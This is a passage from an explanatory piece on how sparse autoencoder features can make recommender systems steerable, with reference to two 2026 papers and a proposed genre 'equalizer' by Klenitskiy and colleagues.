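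Two papers from January 2026 extend the approach. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) inserts a sparse autoencoder into a simpler kind of recommender, finds that most of the autoencoder's entries each respond to a single concept, and uses those entries to steer recommendations. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) looks for entries linked to popularity and adjusts them so that the recommender favours popular items less.

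Editing an interest list built from such entries would change the numbers the ranker uses, whereas it is unclear whether editing "Your Algorithm" does. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest a similar "equalizer" for genres or moods. Some of its controls would affect more than one genre, since in their model one entry was the best match for both animation and children's films, and turning one down would turn down the other. The tests used a three-layer network and public data on films and music, where every item already has a genre. Most posts on X or Reels don't, so a language model would probably have to name the entries, as in earlier work that Klenitskiy and colleagues cite. Engineers would then need to check each name by steering, because a fluent label, like a fluent reason, can be wrong.
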